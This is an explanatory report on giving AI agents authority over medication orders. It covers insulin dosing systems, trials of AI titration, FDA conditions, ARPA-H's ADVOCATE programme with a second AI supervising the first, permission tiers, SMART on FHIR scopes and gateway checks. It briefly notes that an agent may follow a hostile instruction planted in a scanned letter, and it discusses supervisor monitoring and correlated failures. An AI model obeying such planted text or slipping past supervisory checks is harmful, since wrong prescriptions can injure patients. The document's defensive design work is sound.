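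The fallback in step 5 is also well chosen. People with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin, so pausing it altogether when data are missing is less cautious than it might look.

The sensor doesn't capture all the information relevant to dosing. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so Omnipod users can switch on an activity setting that reduces delivery. Tandem's rival system, Control-IQ, has an exercise mode that aims for a glucose level of 140 to 160 mg/dL and suspends basal insulin if it predicts a level below 80, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*.

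### Did patients do better?

The main trial of Control-IQ lasted six months and included 168 people aged 14 or over. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that patients using Control-IQ's automated insulin dosing increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, or about 2.4 hours more a day. The comparison group, who had a pump and a sensor without the automation, stayed at 59%. The automated group also spent less time with low glucose than the comparison group.

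Later results are similar. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials and reports a gain of 11.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 14). In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, more than 9,000 users gained over 10 points and maintained that for a year. That analysis included only people with 12 consecutive months of use, so it leaves out anyone who stopped using the system sooner.

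The Omnipod 5 study followed 240 people and compared their results with an earlier phase on their usual treatment. Time in range rose by 15.6 percentage points in children and 9.3 in adolescents and adults. The study had no parallel control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking part in a study. Three people had severe low glucose, which the investigators did not attribute to the system. One participant developed ketoacidosis after a suspected failure at the infusion site, which can keep insulin from reaching the patient even when the program commands the right dose.

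Handovers between software and people carry their own risks. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of 26 adults on dialysis, whose glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with fully automated delivery and 37.7% with conventional treatment. The one episode of severe low glucose in the automated period happened while the algorithm wasn't running, so an evaluation that counted only the hours when it was running would have missed the episode.

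### What the FDA requires of insulin controllers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised Control-IQ's software in December 2019 and created a new category of device for it. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the conditions for that category. The main ones are:

| Condition | Problem it addresses |
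|---|---|
| Clinical data from the intended patients, covering every approved use | A program that works in adults may fail in children |
| Data for each type of insulin, or a clinical reason why none are needed | Different insulins act at different speeds |
| Readings only from cleared sensors, and commands only to cleared pumps | Bad measurements or unreliable delivery |
| Proof that treatment stays safe when a connection drops and when it returns | Missing data or half-completed commands |
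| A stored record of commands, confirmations, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections | Nobody can otherwise work out what went wrong |
| A study showing that intended users can operate the device safely | Mistakes by patients or clinicians |

The FDA can accept other sensors and pumps if it judges them suitable. It can also require data collection after a product goes on sale. For Control-IQ, it extended a surveillance study to children aged 6 to 13, according to Innolitics' *K200467*.

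When the agency authorised the first controller, it warned that incorrect calculations and commands could occur even with these conditions, MobiHealthNews reported. The agency also listed lost communication and cyberattacks as causes of wrong doses.

An agent writing hospital orders has no equivalent of the cleared sensor. It may take a patient's weight from a nurse's measurement this morning or from a two-year-old clinic letter. The confirmation record requires the pump to report that it received each command, and an agent skips that step if it treats a submitted order as completed.

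### A smart speaker that adjusted insulin

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject a long-acting (basal) insulin once a day. Finding the right dose takes a series of small adjustments, but patients may see a clinician only every three to six months. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an Amazon smart speaker could make those adjustments at home.

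The patient's clinician first chose a starting dose, a target range for glucose before breakfast, and rules for changing the dose. Each day the patient told the speaker their latest glucose reading and how much insulin they had taken. The software applied the clinician's rules and read out the new dose, which took about two minutes. It also had emergency instructions for very low or high glucose.

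The researchers assigned 32 patients from four Stanford clinics to the speaker or to usual care for eight weeks.

| Result | Voice assistant (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to a suitable dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the glucose goal by eight weeks | 81% | 25% |
| Average adherence to insulin | 83% | 50% |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
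| Episodes of mild low glucose | 11 | 10 |

These differences are large, but the trial had only 32 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in glucose control runs from 21 to 91 percentage points. Nobody had severe low glucose, but only 16 patients used the assistant, so the true risk over eight weeks could still be as high as about one in six. The team screened 330 people to enrol the 32, so the participants may have been unusually willing to talk to a speaker every day.

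The benefit probably came from adjusting the dose often. Patients in usual care saw a diabetes clinician only 1.3 times on average, and their glucose got worse during the trial. Software that followed the same rules through a text message or a paper chart might have done nearly as well if patients had kept using it. The trial therefore gives little support for letting AI decide doses, and Nayak and colleagues state plainly that they didn't design it to provide such support.

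### Larger trials, and programs that learn

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to an AI dosing decision, a machine-learning program that read patients' data from the hospital system and recommended the next day's insulin. The five-day trial included 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. Patients whose doses came from the program spent 76.4% of the time with their blood glucose in the target range, compared with 73.6% for those treated by senior specialists. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, which met the trial's preset limit of no more than 6 points worse.

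Doctors reviewed each recommendation on their morning round and adopted 752 of 760, so the trial was a fairly direct test of the program's own doses. But if the doctors rejected the other eight because those doses were dangerous, the program alone would have done worse than the trial's averages. The high rate of agreement also doesn't show that the doctors were checking carefully.

The program's task was narrower than a doctor's. Specialists had already chosen the type of insulin treatment, and the trial excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, or surgery during their hospital stay.

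Few other trials exist. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, most of them small and short. None found an increase in severe low glucose. The review covers only systems with some AI component, so it leaves out most of the evidence on conventional pump software.

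One of the seven, by Pryor and colleagues, replaced a pump's dosing algorithm with a small neural network trained to imitate it. Only six adults used it, each for a week. But a retrospective comparison found that 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. The researchers could check the network this thoroughly because they had a trusted program to compare it with, but no such reference exists for an agent that chooses among thousands of drugs.

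### Warfarin and standing orders

Doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant, also suit calculation. A blood test, the INR, measures how slowly the patient's blood clots, and the clinician raises or lowers the dose to keep the result in a target range. A dose change takes days to have its full effect, so the feedback is much slower than with insulin. A program that reacts to every reading as if the last change had already taken full effect could keep overshooting.

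Rasmussen, Corell and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant therapy*, randomly assigned 54 Danish patients to three groups of 18. Patients in two groups measured their own INR with a meter and got their doses from a computer, which used a different algorithm for each group. Doctors dosed the third group traditionally. The trial was far too small to compare rates of serious bleeding. Because only the computer groups tested themselves at home, any advantage they had could also come from the home testing instead of the algorithm.

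A dosing formula may not work equally well everywhere. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a warfarin dosing calculator to guide individualized dosing*, note that a widely available calculator was based on European and American patients, and that nobody had verified its accuracy in Chinese patients. The calculator would still produce a precise-looking dose for them. A hospital that buys an agent tested elsewhere faces the same problem.

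People also change doses under standing orders, in which a doctor authorises nurses, pharmacists or other staff in advance to make specified changes, such as raising insulin by two units if morning glucose stays high. Nayak and colleagues note that some health systems already have nurses and pharmacists adjust insulin this way. Their voice assistant was in effect a standing order carried out by software, as would be any reflex orders that an agent issued under a signed magnesium protocol.

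Software can follow such a protocol every day without forgetting a step, but a nurse can notice that the patient sounds confused or has stopped eating, even if the protocol doesn't include those checks. The most useful trial would give a nurse and an agent the same protocol and the same number of patient contacts. Comparing the agent with a clinic that rarely changes the dose mostly measures the value of more frequent contact.

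### Language models that talk but don't choose the dose

A newer product, from UpDoc, combines the standing order with a language model. In June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first medical-device software with a patient-facing large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens* (2026). The clearance letter, reproduced by Innolitics, is dated December 2025.

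The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes insulin-dosing software for which a clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the adjustment rules. Patients report their readings by voice, text or a connected device, and a separate part of the software calculates the dose. The FDA has agreed in advance to certain future changes to the software, but the company must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. It must also show an error rate of zero for unit conversions. A mix-up over units led to the 38½-tablet overdose at UCSF.

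The clearance is weaker evidence than the pump trials. UpDoc obtained it by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable", but the company did test whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely.

A language model can still cause dosing errors when fixed rules calculate the dose. If a patient says their glucose was 115 and the software records 150, the rules may correctly calculate an increase that the patient doesn't need. Reading the number back to the patient would catch many such mistakes, and a connected glucose meter would avoid them.

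### ADVOCATE: from insulin to heart failure

The US government is now paying for a much more ambitious version. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) funds high-risk medical research, and its ADVOCATE programme aims to produce an FDA-authorised agent that manages heart disease between clinic visits. Hughes (2026) reported the awards on 11 September in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*.

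ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) says an AI agent should autonomously manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart failure and atrial fibrillation. It also mentions new prescriptions as a possible action. A clinician would "prescribe" the agent to a patient. The health system would decide which actions the agent may take and require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations.

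A second AI would supervise the first. It would judge the risk and uncertainty of each action, then either allow the action or refer it to a clinician. If the first agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor could switch that agent to a safe mode. ARPA-H's stated goal is to move beyond having clinicians approve every output before treatment changes.

ARPA-H chose Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc to build competing patient-facing agents, and Stanford to build the supervisor. Duke and Kaiser Permanente will test the systems in their clinics, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently.

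At least two of the three companies plan to limit the language model's authority. UpDoc will use clinician-written rules to check every proposed action before it takes effect. Atman's language model will talk to patients and interpret records, but a separate rules engine will make the clinical decisions, according to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026). That engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses, which reflects how much harder heart failure is to manage than basal insulin. Its decisions will still depend on the language model, which could misread a blood result and lead the engine to apply the wrong rule.

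The programme's error targets look loose. ARPA-H wants a serious error rate below 5% after the first year and below 3% after the second, but doesn't specify whether the rate is per action, per conversation or per patient. If it is per prescription change, 3% is more than four times the estimated rate of potentially severe prescribing errors in English hospitals and nearly 90 times the rate in English primary care. The targets decide which teams continue after tests with simulated patients and aren't standards for general release, but an agent that only just met them would still depend heavily on its supervisor.

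If the supervisor catches 95% of serious errors, a 3% error rate falls to 0.15%, or about one in 670. That assumes the two systems fail for different reasons. ARPA-H requires the teams to develop and train them independently, which should help. But it excludes proposals to build a foundation model from scratch, so both systems could use the same commercial model, and both will learn from the same health systems' records.

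ADVOCATE has no results yet. If the schedule started with the September awards, the first prototypes are due around March 2027 and the first independent tests, on synthetic patients, about three months later. The companies must submit their applications to the FDA within 24 months of the award. Atman plans to request permission for a clinical study at month 12, and to run its system in "shadow mode", where its decisions don't affect care, before applying for authorisation. The supervisor follows a separate route, in which the FDA qualifies it as a tool for evaluating other devices. Large randomised comparisons with usual care are scheduled for the final 15 months.

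### What the successful programs have in common

The insulin systems share several features that make a wrong dose easier to prevent, notice or correct. A general language-model agent with access to a hospital EHR has few of these features by default.

| Feature | Insulin pump | Voice assistant | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of drugs | Insulin | One basal insulin | Anything the EHR can order |
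| Measurement | Every five minutes | Daily | Whatever tests staff have done |
| Feedback on a dose | Minutes to hours | Days | Hours to months, depending on the drug |
| Limits on each change | Built into the dosing program | Clinician's rules and maximum dose | None unless the hospital adds them |
| Fallback | Preset basal rate | Emergency rules, then a clinician | Different for every drug |

The conventional pump programs and the voice assistant also calculate the same dose from the same inputs, which a language model may not do. A hospital can avoid that problem by having a fixed program calculate the dose.

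A hospital could give an agent most of these features for some tasks. Potassium replacement on a monitored ward, for example, involves one substance, a reliable blood test and an effect that staff can measure within hours. The hospital can cap the dose, require a repeat test before the next one, and call a nurse if the result doesn't arrive. A language model could find the relevant results and explain the plan to staff while a fixed program calculated the dose.

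Utah's renewals involve a narrow range of actions and no dose changes, but they lack measurement and quick feedback. Starting an antidepressant is a worse fit because it can take weeks to tell whether the drug is helping, and no blood test measures improvement. Heart failure is in between. Patients can measure their blood pressure and weight at home every day, but checking potassium and kidney function usually requires a blood test, and treatment involves four classes of drugs with overlapping effects.

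The fallback for lost data needs the most thought. An insulin pump can return to a basal rate that already suits the patient. But if an agent managing a diuretic loses access to blood results, continuing the current dose may dehydrate a patient who has started vomiting, while stopping it may let fluid build up in the lungs. Neither is safe for every patient, so the agent has to reach a clinician who can decide, and the hospital has to make sure someone answers.

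## How could permission be divided by action, drug and patient?

A hospital could let an agent order potassium replacement under a protocol but require a doctor's signature when it orders an anticoagulant. Most published schemes for medical AI instead give a whole system one level of autonomy, as engineers do with self-driving cars.

### Levels of autonomy

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) deals most directly with orders. At level L0, a system explains medicine in general terms, at L1 it extracts and summarises information from records, and at L2 it makes recommendations about a particular patient. An L2 system can't change the record, so clinicians have to turn its text into orders, which adds work and can introduce copying errors. L3 agents prepare the orders directly, but the paper limits them to "draft-and-queue" actions, which have no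 effect until a clinician has reviewed them. Ye and colleagues expect later systems to carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without a signature for each one, which leaves open which orders are low-risk.

Other schemes give the same arrangement a different number. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) classifies an agent as level 2 if a clinician reviews everything before it takes effect. Its level 3 means full autonomy, which no current system fully reaches. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) also places human confirmation at level 2, but its scale runs up to 5. A hospital can therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim that an agent is "level 3".

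Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A hospital can limit a very capable agent to drafting, and may have good reason to if its records are poor. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly ties autonomy to how much accountability an organisation is willing to take on. In that scheme, an agent can act under supervision if people can interrupt it and reverse its actions. This condition is harder to meet for medicines than for most office work, because nobody can take back a tablet that the patient has swallowed.

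### Why one level is too coarse

If a hospital let its agent act alone, that permission would apply equally to antihistamines and anticoagulants, to renewals and new prescriptions, and to patients with blood results from yesterday and those with none for two years.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) solves part of this problem by separating an agent's level of autonomy from its permission to take part in a particular action. The levels are observing (A0), recommending (A1), acting after approval (A2), acting alone within set limits (A3) and delegating work to other agents (A4). Under such a scheme, one agent could have A3 for renewals, A2 for dose changes and no permission to start a medicine.

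Permission also needs to be divided by drug and by patient. Utah's second agreement, with Legion, already divides it by drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limited that agreement to non-controlled psychiatric maintenance medicines. Dividing permission by patient is less common, although the same renewal can be safe for one person and dangerous for another.

### Five permission tiers

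The tiers below combine these schemes with the evidence on checks, alerts and dosing programs. They aren't an official standard, and a hospital could reasonably set some of the boundaries differently.

| Tier | Allowed actions | Eligible drugs | Required data | Review | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Find and summarise information | All | Records relevant to the patient's current care | Clinician checks important values at their source | Suspend if summaries misstate results |
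| Propose | Suggest any change | All | Current medicines, allergies and reason for treatment | Clinician writes a separate order | Suspend for a drug if clinicians reject most suggestions |
| Draft for signature | Prepare new orders, renewals, changes and stops | Hospital formulary, with a separately calculated dose for high-alert medicines | As above, plus dated results and measurements that affect the dose | Clinician signs every order, then a pharmacist verifies it | No non-urgent drafts while the queue is full; return to "propose" if a serious error reaches a patient |
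| Act within a protocol, then report | Take steps that a clinician has authorised in advance for that patient | Drugs with a measurable effect and a fixed maximum dose | Every value in the protocol, recent and taken directly from its source | Clinician reviews every action before harm is likely to develop | Halt if a result is missing or out of range, or the dose reaches its limit |
| Act alone | Renew, or start a treatment from a short approved list | Drugs for which one wrong supply is unlikely to cause serious harm | Identity, current prescription, allergies and interacting medicines | Random sample, plus every complaint and incident | Return to "draft" after a serious error or a significant software change |

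The agent's tier should vary by request. The action, the drug and the patient's data each set a limit, and the strictest one should apply.

| Request | Limit from action | Limit from drug | Limit from patient's data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew cetirizine, an antihistamine, with complete data | Act alone | Act alone | Act alone | Act alone |
| Renew apixaban, with recent blood results | Act alone | Draft | Act alone | Draft |
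| Replace potassium on a monitored ward | Protocol | Protocol | Protocol | Protocol |
| Replace potassium when the repeat test is overdue | Protocol | Protocol | Propose | Propose |

The limits for action, drug and patient shouldn't be averaged. An anticoagulant can still cause harm when the patient's record is complete, and a missing potassium result still matters when the action is simple.

### What makes an order risky?

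**Severity** is the most obvious factor. A hospital should judge it by the worst plausible result of a wrong order, because the average wrong anticoagulant renewal may well cause no harm.

**Reversibility** depends on whether the drug's effects can be undone, as well as whether the order can be cancelled. Staff can cancel an apixaban order in seconds, but according to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the drug's effect can last at least 24 hours after the final dose. Dialysis removes little of the drug, and the FDA doesn't expect vitamin K, which reverses warfarin, to work. The label listed an antidote for adults in April 2025, but a patient who needs it is already in an emergency.

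**Speed of harm** determines whether later review is useful. A daily check is soon enough for most acne creams but far too late for intravenous potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm within minutes if the dose is too high or runs too fast, so its protocol needs a repeat test before each further dose. But when harm is slow, weeks of wrong orders can build up before anybody notices a pattern.

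**Monitoring** can reveal an error before it does harm. Glucose sensors can do this for insulin, and INR tests can do it for warfarin. Clinicians don't routinely use an equivalent test to adjust apixaban doses, so the first sign of an excessive dose may be bleeding.

Data completeness varies from patient to patient. An agent may have everything it needs to renew one person's blood pressure tablets but lack the note showing that a hospital stopped the same tablets for someone else.

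### One apixaban renewal

Suppose an 81-year-old takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The prescription is running out. Since the last renewal, the patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, has risen from 1.2 to 1.6 mg/dL.

For most patients with this condition, the recommended dose in the FDA label is 5 mg twice a day. It falls to 2.5 mg twice a day if at least two of these apply:

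- age 80 or over
- body weight of 60 kg or less
- creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more

Assuming a weight of 74 kg, the patient met only the age criterion for a lower dose at the last renewal, so 5 mg was correct. The new creatinine result meets a second criterion, so the recommended dose is now 2.5 mg. Renewing the order unchanged would supply twice that dose. The drug, strength and instructions would match the patient's bottle and the pharmacy's history, and the patient might feel well.

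Renewals therefore aren't automatically low-risk. Doctronic's proposal, part of its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes routine refills as lower-risk encounters that could receive less regulatory scrutiny. That is probably right for cetirizine. But renewing apixaban unchanged is a dosing decision, and the dose can become wrong without any new test. If a patient has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL and weighs 74 kg, the recommended dose halves on their 80th birthday.

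Here is what an agent could do for the 81-year-old at each tier:

| Tier | Agent's action | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Shows the creatinine result when a doctor asks about kidney function | Nobody asks |
| Propose | Suggests 2.5 mg and lists the patient's age, creatinine and test date | The suggestion goes unread, and the patient keeps taking 5 mg |
| Draft for signature | Prepares an order to stop 5 mg and one to start 2.5 mg | The doctor signs only one, leaving the patient with both strengths or neither |
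| Act within a protocol, then report | Lowers the dose under a rule that a doctor signed for this patient | A brief illness caused the rise, and the dose stays too low after recovery |
| Act alone, renewals only | Should escalate, because it may not change the dose | The agent lacks the result and renews 5 mg for up to 90 days |

Drafting looks like the best fit. The dose rule is simple enough for a protocol, but it doesn't explain why the creatinine rose, and a doctor might want to repeat the test, look for dehydration or review the patient's other medicines. The software should link the two orders so that the doctor signs both together, and somebody should tell the patient what to do with any 5 mg tablets left at home.

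An agent could also reduce the dose when it shouldn't. A 75-year-old who weighs 74 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 meets only one criterion and should stay on 5 mg, because too little apixaban raises the risk of stroke. The criteria apply only to atrial fibrillation, so if the 81-year-old were taking apixaban in the early months after a blood clot in the leg, the same creatinine result wouldn't trigger the reduction. The agent therefore has to know why the patient takes the drug, which a pharmacy's dispensing history may not show.

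A unit mismatch could also cause an error. Pfizer gives the creatinine threshold as both 1.5 mg/dL and 133 micromoles per litre. If a program compared this patient's 1.6 mg/dL with 133, it would wrongly classify the kidney function as acceptable.

### Limits outside the model

Telling a language model never to renew apixaban without a creatinine result is worthwhile, but it isn't a reliable control because the model may misread the record, act differently on a second run or follow a hostile instruction in a scanned letter. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes typical healthcare agents as having read-only access, templated actions and narrow permissions. It also notes that a missed blood test or allergy can do more harm than a wrong sentence.

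A separate, fixed program should therefore sit between the agent and the EHR. The agent would submit a request, and only this gateway would be able to write to the medication record. For the apixaban renewal, it could run these checks in order:

1. **Credential.** The agent's digital pass covers this patient and hasn't expired.
2. **Formulary.** The agent may renew apixaban, but only as a draft.
3. **Data.** The record contains the patient's age, the reason for treatment and a recent creatinine result with its unit.
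4. **Dose.** A fixed calculation gives 2.5 mg, while the agent has requested 5 mg.
5. **Volume.** The agent is within its hourly limit, and no other apixaban order is waiting.

The fourth check fails, so the gateway blocks the renewal and sends the case to a clinician with the patient's age and creatinine result. The renewal stays blocked even if the model has written a persuasive argument for 5 mg.

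The data required can vary by patient. The gateway doesn't need a weight for this renewal, because age and creatinine already satisfy two criteria. If the creatinine were 1.2, weight would decide the dose, and the gateway should block the renewal without a recent weight.

Rate limits reduce the damage from a fault that affects every order. Suppose a software update makes an agent double each dose, and staff notice after two hours. An agent that writes 75 orders an hour would have written 150 wrong ones by then, compared with 20 under a limit of ten an hour. The limit should apply to orders that take effect without a signature, and it needs an exception process so that it doesn't block urgent treatment during a busy night.

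Permissions should also expire. A hospital might authorise a protocol for 90 days, after which the agent goes back to only drafting orders unless someone has reviewed the results and extended the authorisation. Otherwise, a temporary permission can easily become permanent because nobody remembers to remove it.

Refusing to act can also endanger the patient. The FDA's most prominent warning on apixaban is that stopping it early increases the risk of clots. If the gateway blocks a renewal and the patient has six tablets left, a clinician has three days to decide before the patient runs out. The gateway should include that deadline in the escalation and alert someone else if the first clinician doesn't respond.

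### What SMART on FHIR can restrict

An existing standard, SMART on FHIR, lets an EHR limit an app's access by giving it a digital pass that carries specific permissions, called scopes. HL7's *SMART App Launch* (2023) covers both apps that a person opens and "backend services" that run with no user present, as an autonomous agent might.

A scope specifies whose data an app can use, which type of record it can use, and whether it can create, read, update, delete or search those records. The scope `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` lets an app read and search one patient's medication orders. Adding `c` lets it create them.

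A patient-level scope limits an agent to one patient's chart, which would prevent some wrong-patient errors, but not if the EHR opened the wrong chart to begin with. A user-level scope gives an app access based on what the clinician can access, so an agent that uses a doctor's permissions may be able to order insulin because the doctor can. Older scopes can be even broader. Greenway Health's *Authorization Scopes* includes the example `user/*.write`, which grants write access to every type of record the user can access. An agent should have its own credential, with no more access than its task requires.

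Scopes are too broad to enforce the tiers by themselves. HL7's *Scopes and Launch Context*, a draft of the system's second version, gives the example of an app that needs to add blood pressure readings but gets permission to add any kind of observation. Likewise, permission to create a MedicationRequest can cover both vitamin D and insulin, at any dose.

Permission to create orders can cover both drafts and active orders. Withholding the update permission would stop an agent from activating its own draft, but the agent could still create a second order that was active from the start. The EHR or gateway therefore has to inspect the status of each new order.

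The draft lets a server narrow a scope with search filters, but it requires support only for filters based on a record's category. For medication orders, the category usually records the setting, such as inpatient or outpatient, so it can't separate vitamin D from insulin. A filter that refers to a list of approved drug codes would come closer to a formulary, but HL7 labelled that feature experimental. FHIR's standard search filters for medication orders don't include the dose, so a dose limit needs separate software.

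US requirements focus on reading. HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities*, a draft of the next US edition, requires certified systems to support reading and searching medication orders, but its required scopes don't include permission to create or change them. A hospital that wants to give an agent write access may therefore have to rely on whatever its EHR vendor offers.

A newer proposal, *SMART Permission Tickets*, treats scopes as an upper limit on access. The organisation that holds the data grants only what both the ticket and the app's request allow, and can then apply stricter local rules. The proposal concerns data sharing between organisations, but a prescribing gateway could work the same way. The scope would allow medication orders in general, and hospital rules would limit them to particular drugs and doses.

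### How many clean cases are enough?

A hospital also has to decide when to move an agent to a higher tier. Suppose clinicians review 250 of the agent's renewals and find no serious errors. If the true serious error rate is *p*, the chance of 250 clean cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. This is the upper 95% confidence limit on the serious error rate. When a review finds no serious errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this limit.

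| Cases reviewed | Upper limit with no serious errors | Upper limit with one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% |
| 8,700 | 0.034% | 0.055% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

Under Doctronic's signed agreement, the first phase would end after 250 renewals and the second after a total of 1,250, if each patient has one renewal. A serious error rate of 0.24% would mean 240 serious errors in every 100,000 renewals. The true rate could be far lower, but 1,250 renewals without a serious error wouldn't prove it.

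These limits describe the average case. Doctronic's original formulary had 192 entries, so 250 patients would average 1.3 cases per entry, and some drugs might have none. Some accounts, including Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), describe 250 reviews per drug class instead. That would be better, but Doctronic's class of anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs includes aspirin as well as apixaban, so an agent could pass even if 240 of the 250 reviews were aspirin renewals.

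The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 40%, the upper limit after 250 apparently clean cases rises from 1.2% to 3%. In several of the experiments on AI-assisted work, clinicians caught 40% of errors or fewer, so a hospital should measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it relies on their verdicts.

Agreement with doctors is an even less direct measure. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a joint letter about the Utah pilot that agreement rates alone don't establish that an AI is safe to use independently. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risk. This is a good sign, but two doctors can agree on most renewals and both miss the rising creatinine. The Utah finding also suggests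 that a very high agreement threshold could fail a good agent because its reviewers have different habits. Promotion should depend mainly on serious errors, with agreement as a supporting measure.

Testing on simulated cases can provide some of the missing evidence faster. Suppose 2% of apixaban renewals involve a patient who has newly crossed a dose threshold. A run of 250 ordinary renewals would include about five such patients, too few to learn much. A hospital could instead build 300 simulated cases like the 81-year-old's. If the agent handled all of them correctly, its failure rate on that problem would probably be below 1%, so these failures would affect at most 0.02% of all apixaban renewals. The result would apply only to the problem the hospital thought to test, and only if the simulated cases resembled real ones.

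An agent can also qualify for more write access for only part of its work. Ye and colleagues prefer a system that is 99% accurate on the 20% of cases it accepts to one that is 80% accurate on 80% of cases. Out of 1,000 requests, the first system would act on 200 and get two wrong, while the second would act on 800 and get 160 wrong. A hospital could start by letting the agent act only for patients whose records are complete and send everyone else to a clinician. It would then need to check that the excluded patients weren't waiting much longer for treatment.

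### When should an agent lose permission?

Changing the underlying model can invalidate the evidence for an agent's promotion. A new version may be better on average but worse at reading one laboratory's results. New instructions, tools or drug codes can also invalidate it, so a hospital needs a list of changes that automatically return the agent to drafting.

After each update, a hospital could run the new version on 1,250 past cases without letting any orders take effect, and have clinicians examine every case in which the old and new versions differ, instead of starting over. If the versions agree on 1,240 cases, ten need close review. But both versions might make the same mistake in the other 1,240, so clinicians should sample those too. If the agent interviews patients, replaying old transcripts can't show whether the new version would ask different questions, so testing that requires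 new supervised conversations.

A hospital needs to set its rule for serious errors in advance. Suppose an agent has handled 1,250 renewals and its true error rate equals the English primary care estimate of one potentially severe error in 2,900. The chance of at least one such error is about 35%, so a single error is weak evidence that the agent's true rate is higher. The chance of two or more is only 7%, and the chance of three or more is about 1%.

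A sensible rule would suspend an agent's autonomous renewals of the affected drug after one serious error while staff investigate, and limit the agent to drafting orders for the whole drug class after two. A good agent will sometimes lose autonomy through bad luck, but the extra work for reviewers and some delay for patients usually do much less harm than leaving a faulty agent in place. If the investigation finds a cause that could affect other drugs, such as a unit error, the agent should lose autonomy for those as well.

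Demoting the agent works only if enough clinicians are available to take over. A hospital that has cut its review staff because the agent was doing well may hesitate to require 600 clinician signatures a day again, so it should practise the change before it needs to make it.

### The argument for promoting agents faster

Strict standards can take an impractically long time to meet. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in the pilot's first nine months, or at most 67 a month. At that pace, the AI would reach 1,250 cases in about 19 months and 8,700 in 11 years, by which time the company or its competitors would have replaced the model many times.

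Meanwhile, some patients would go without treatment. According to Doctronic's proposal, at least part of every Utah county but five has a shortage of primary care doctors. The proposal also describes patients who find out at the pharmacy that their prescription has expired, then wait while the pharmacist tries to reach the prescriber. For someone on apixaban, that wait could increase the risk of a stroke. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy hopes that an AI can cut waits of weeks or months to minutes, and argues that the value of the data from its pilot will probably outweigh the remaining risks.

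Suppose that 0.1% of an agent's renewals contain a serious error and that reviewers catch half of those. Removing review would let through five more serious errors per 10,000 renewals. If waiting for review causes 5% of patients to run out of medicine, removing it would also prevent 500 gaps in treatment. For an antihistamine, almost any patient would accept that trade if the errors were as minor as the gaps. For apixaban, both the errors and the gaps could be dangerous, and whether to remove review depends on how long the gaps last. These figures are invented, and a pilot should measure the real ones before it reduces review.

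The case for promoting an agent quickly is weakened by the fact that patients can benefit from the agent before it is promoted. Under supervision, it can still interview the patient at midnight, collect the records and prepare the renewal. A doctor who works through a queue of prepared renewals can serve far more patients than one who books an appointment for each. Promotion saves the time between the draft and the signature. If that is ten minutes, there is little reason to hurry. If it is three days because no doctor is available, the hospital or company should consider hiring more reviewers as well as removing the review.

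Supervised use also produces better evidence, because a doctor examines every case. A larger supervised programme, or several that pool results for the same version of an agent, could reach 8,700 cases in months.

ACP adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication of the medicine. An agent could also notice some of these, and it may ask more questions than a hurried doctor. But if it is allowed only to renew or escalate, the benefit of noticing them depends on how reliably it escalates.

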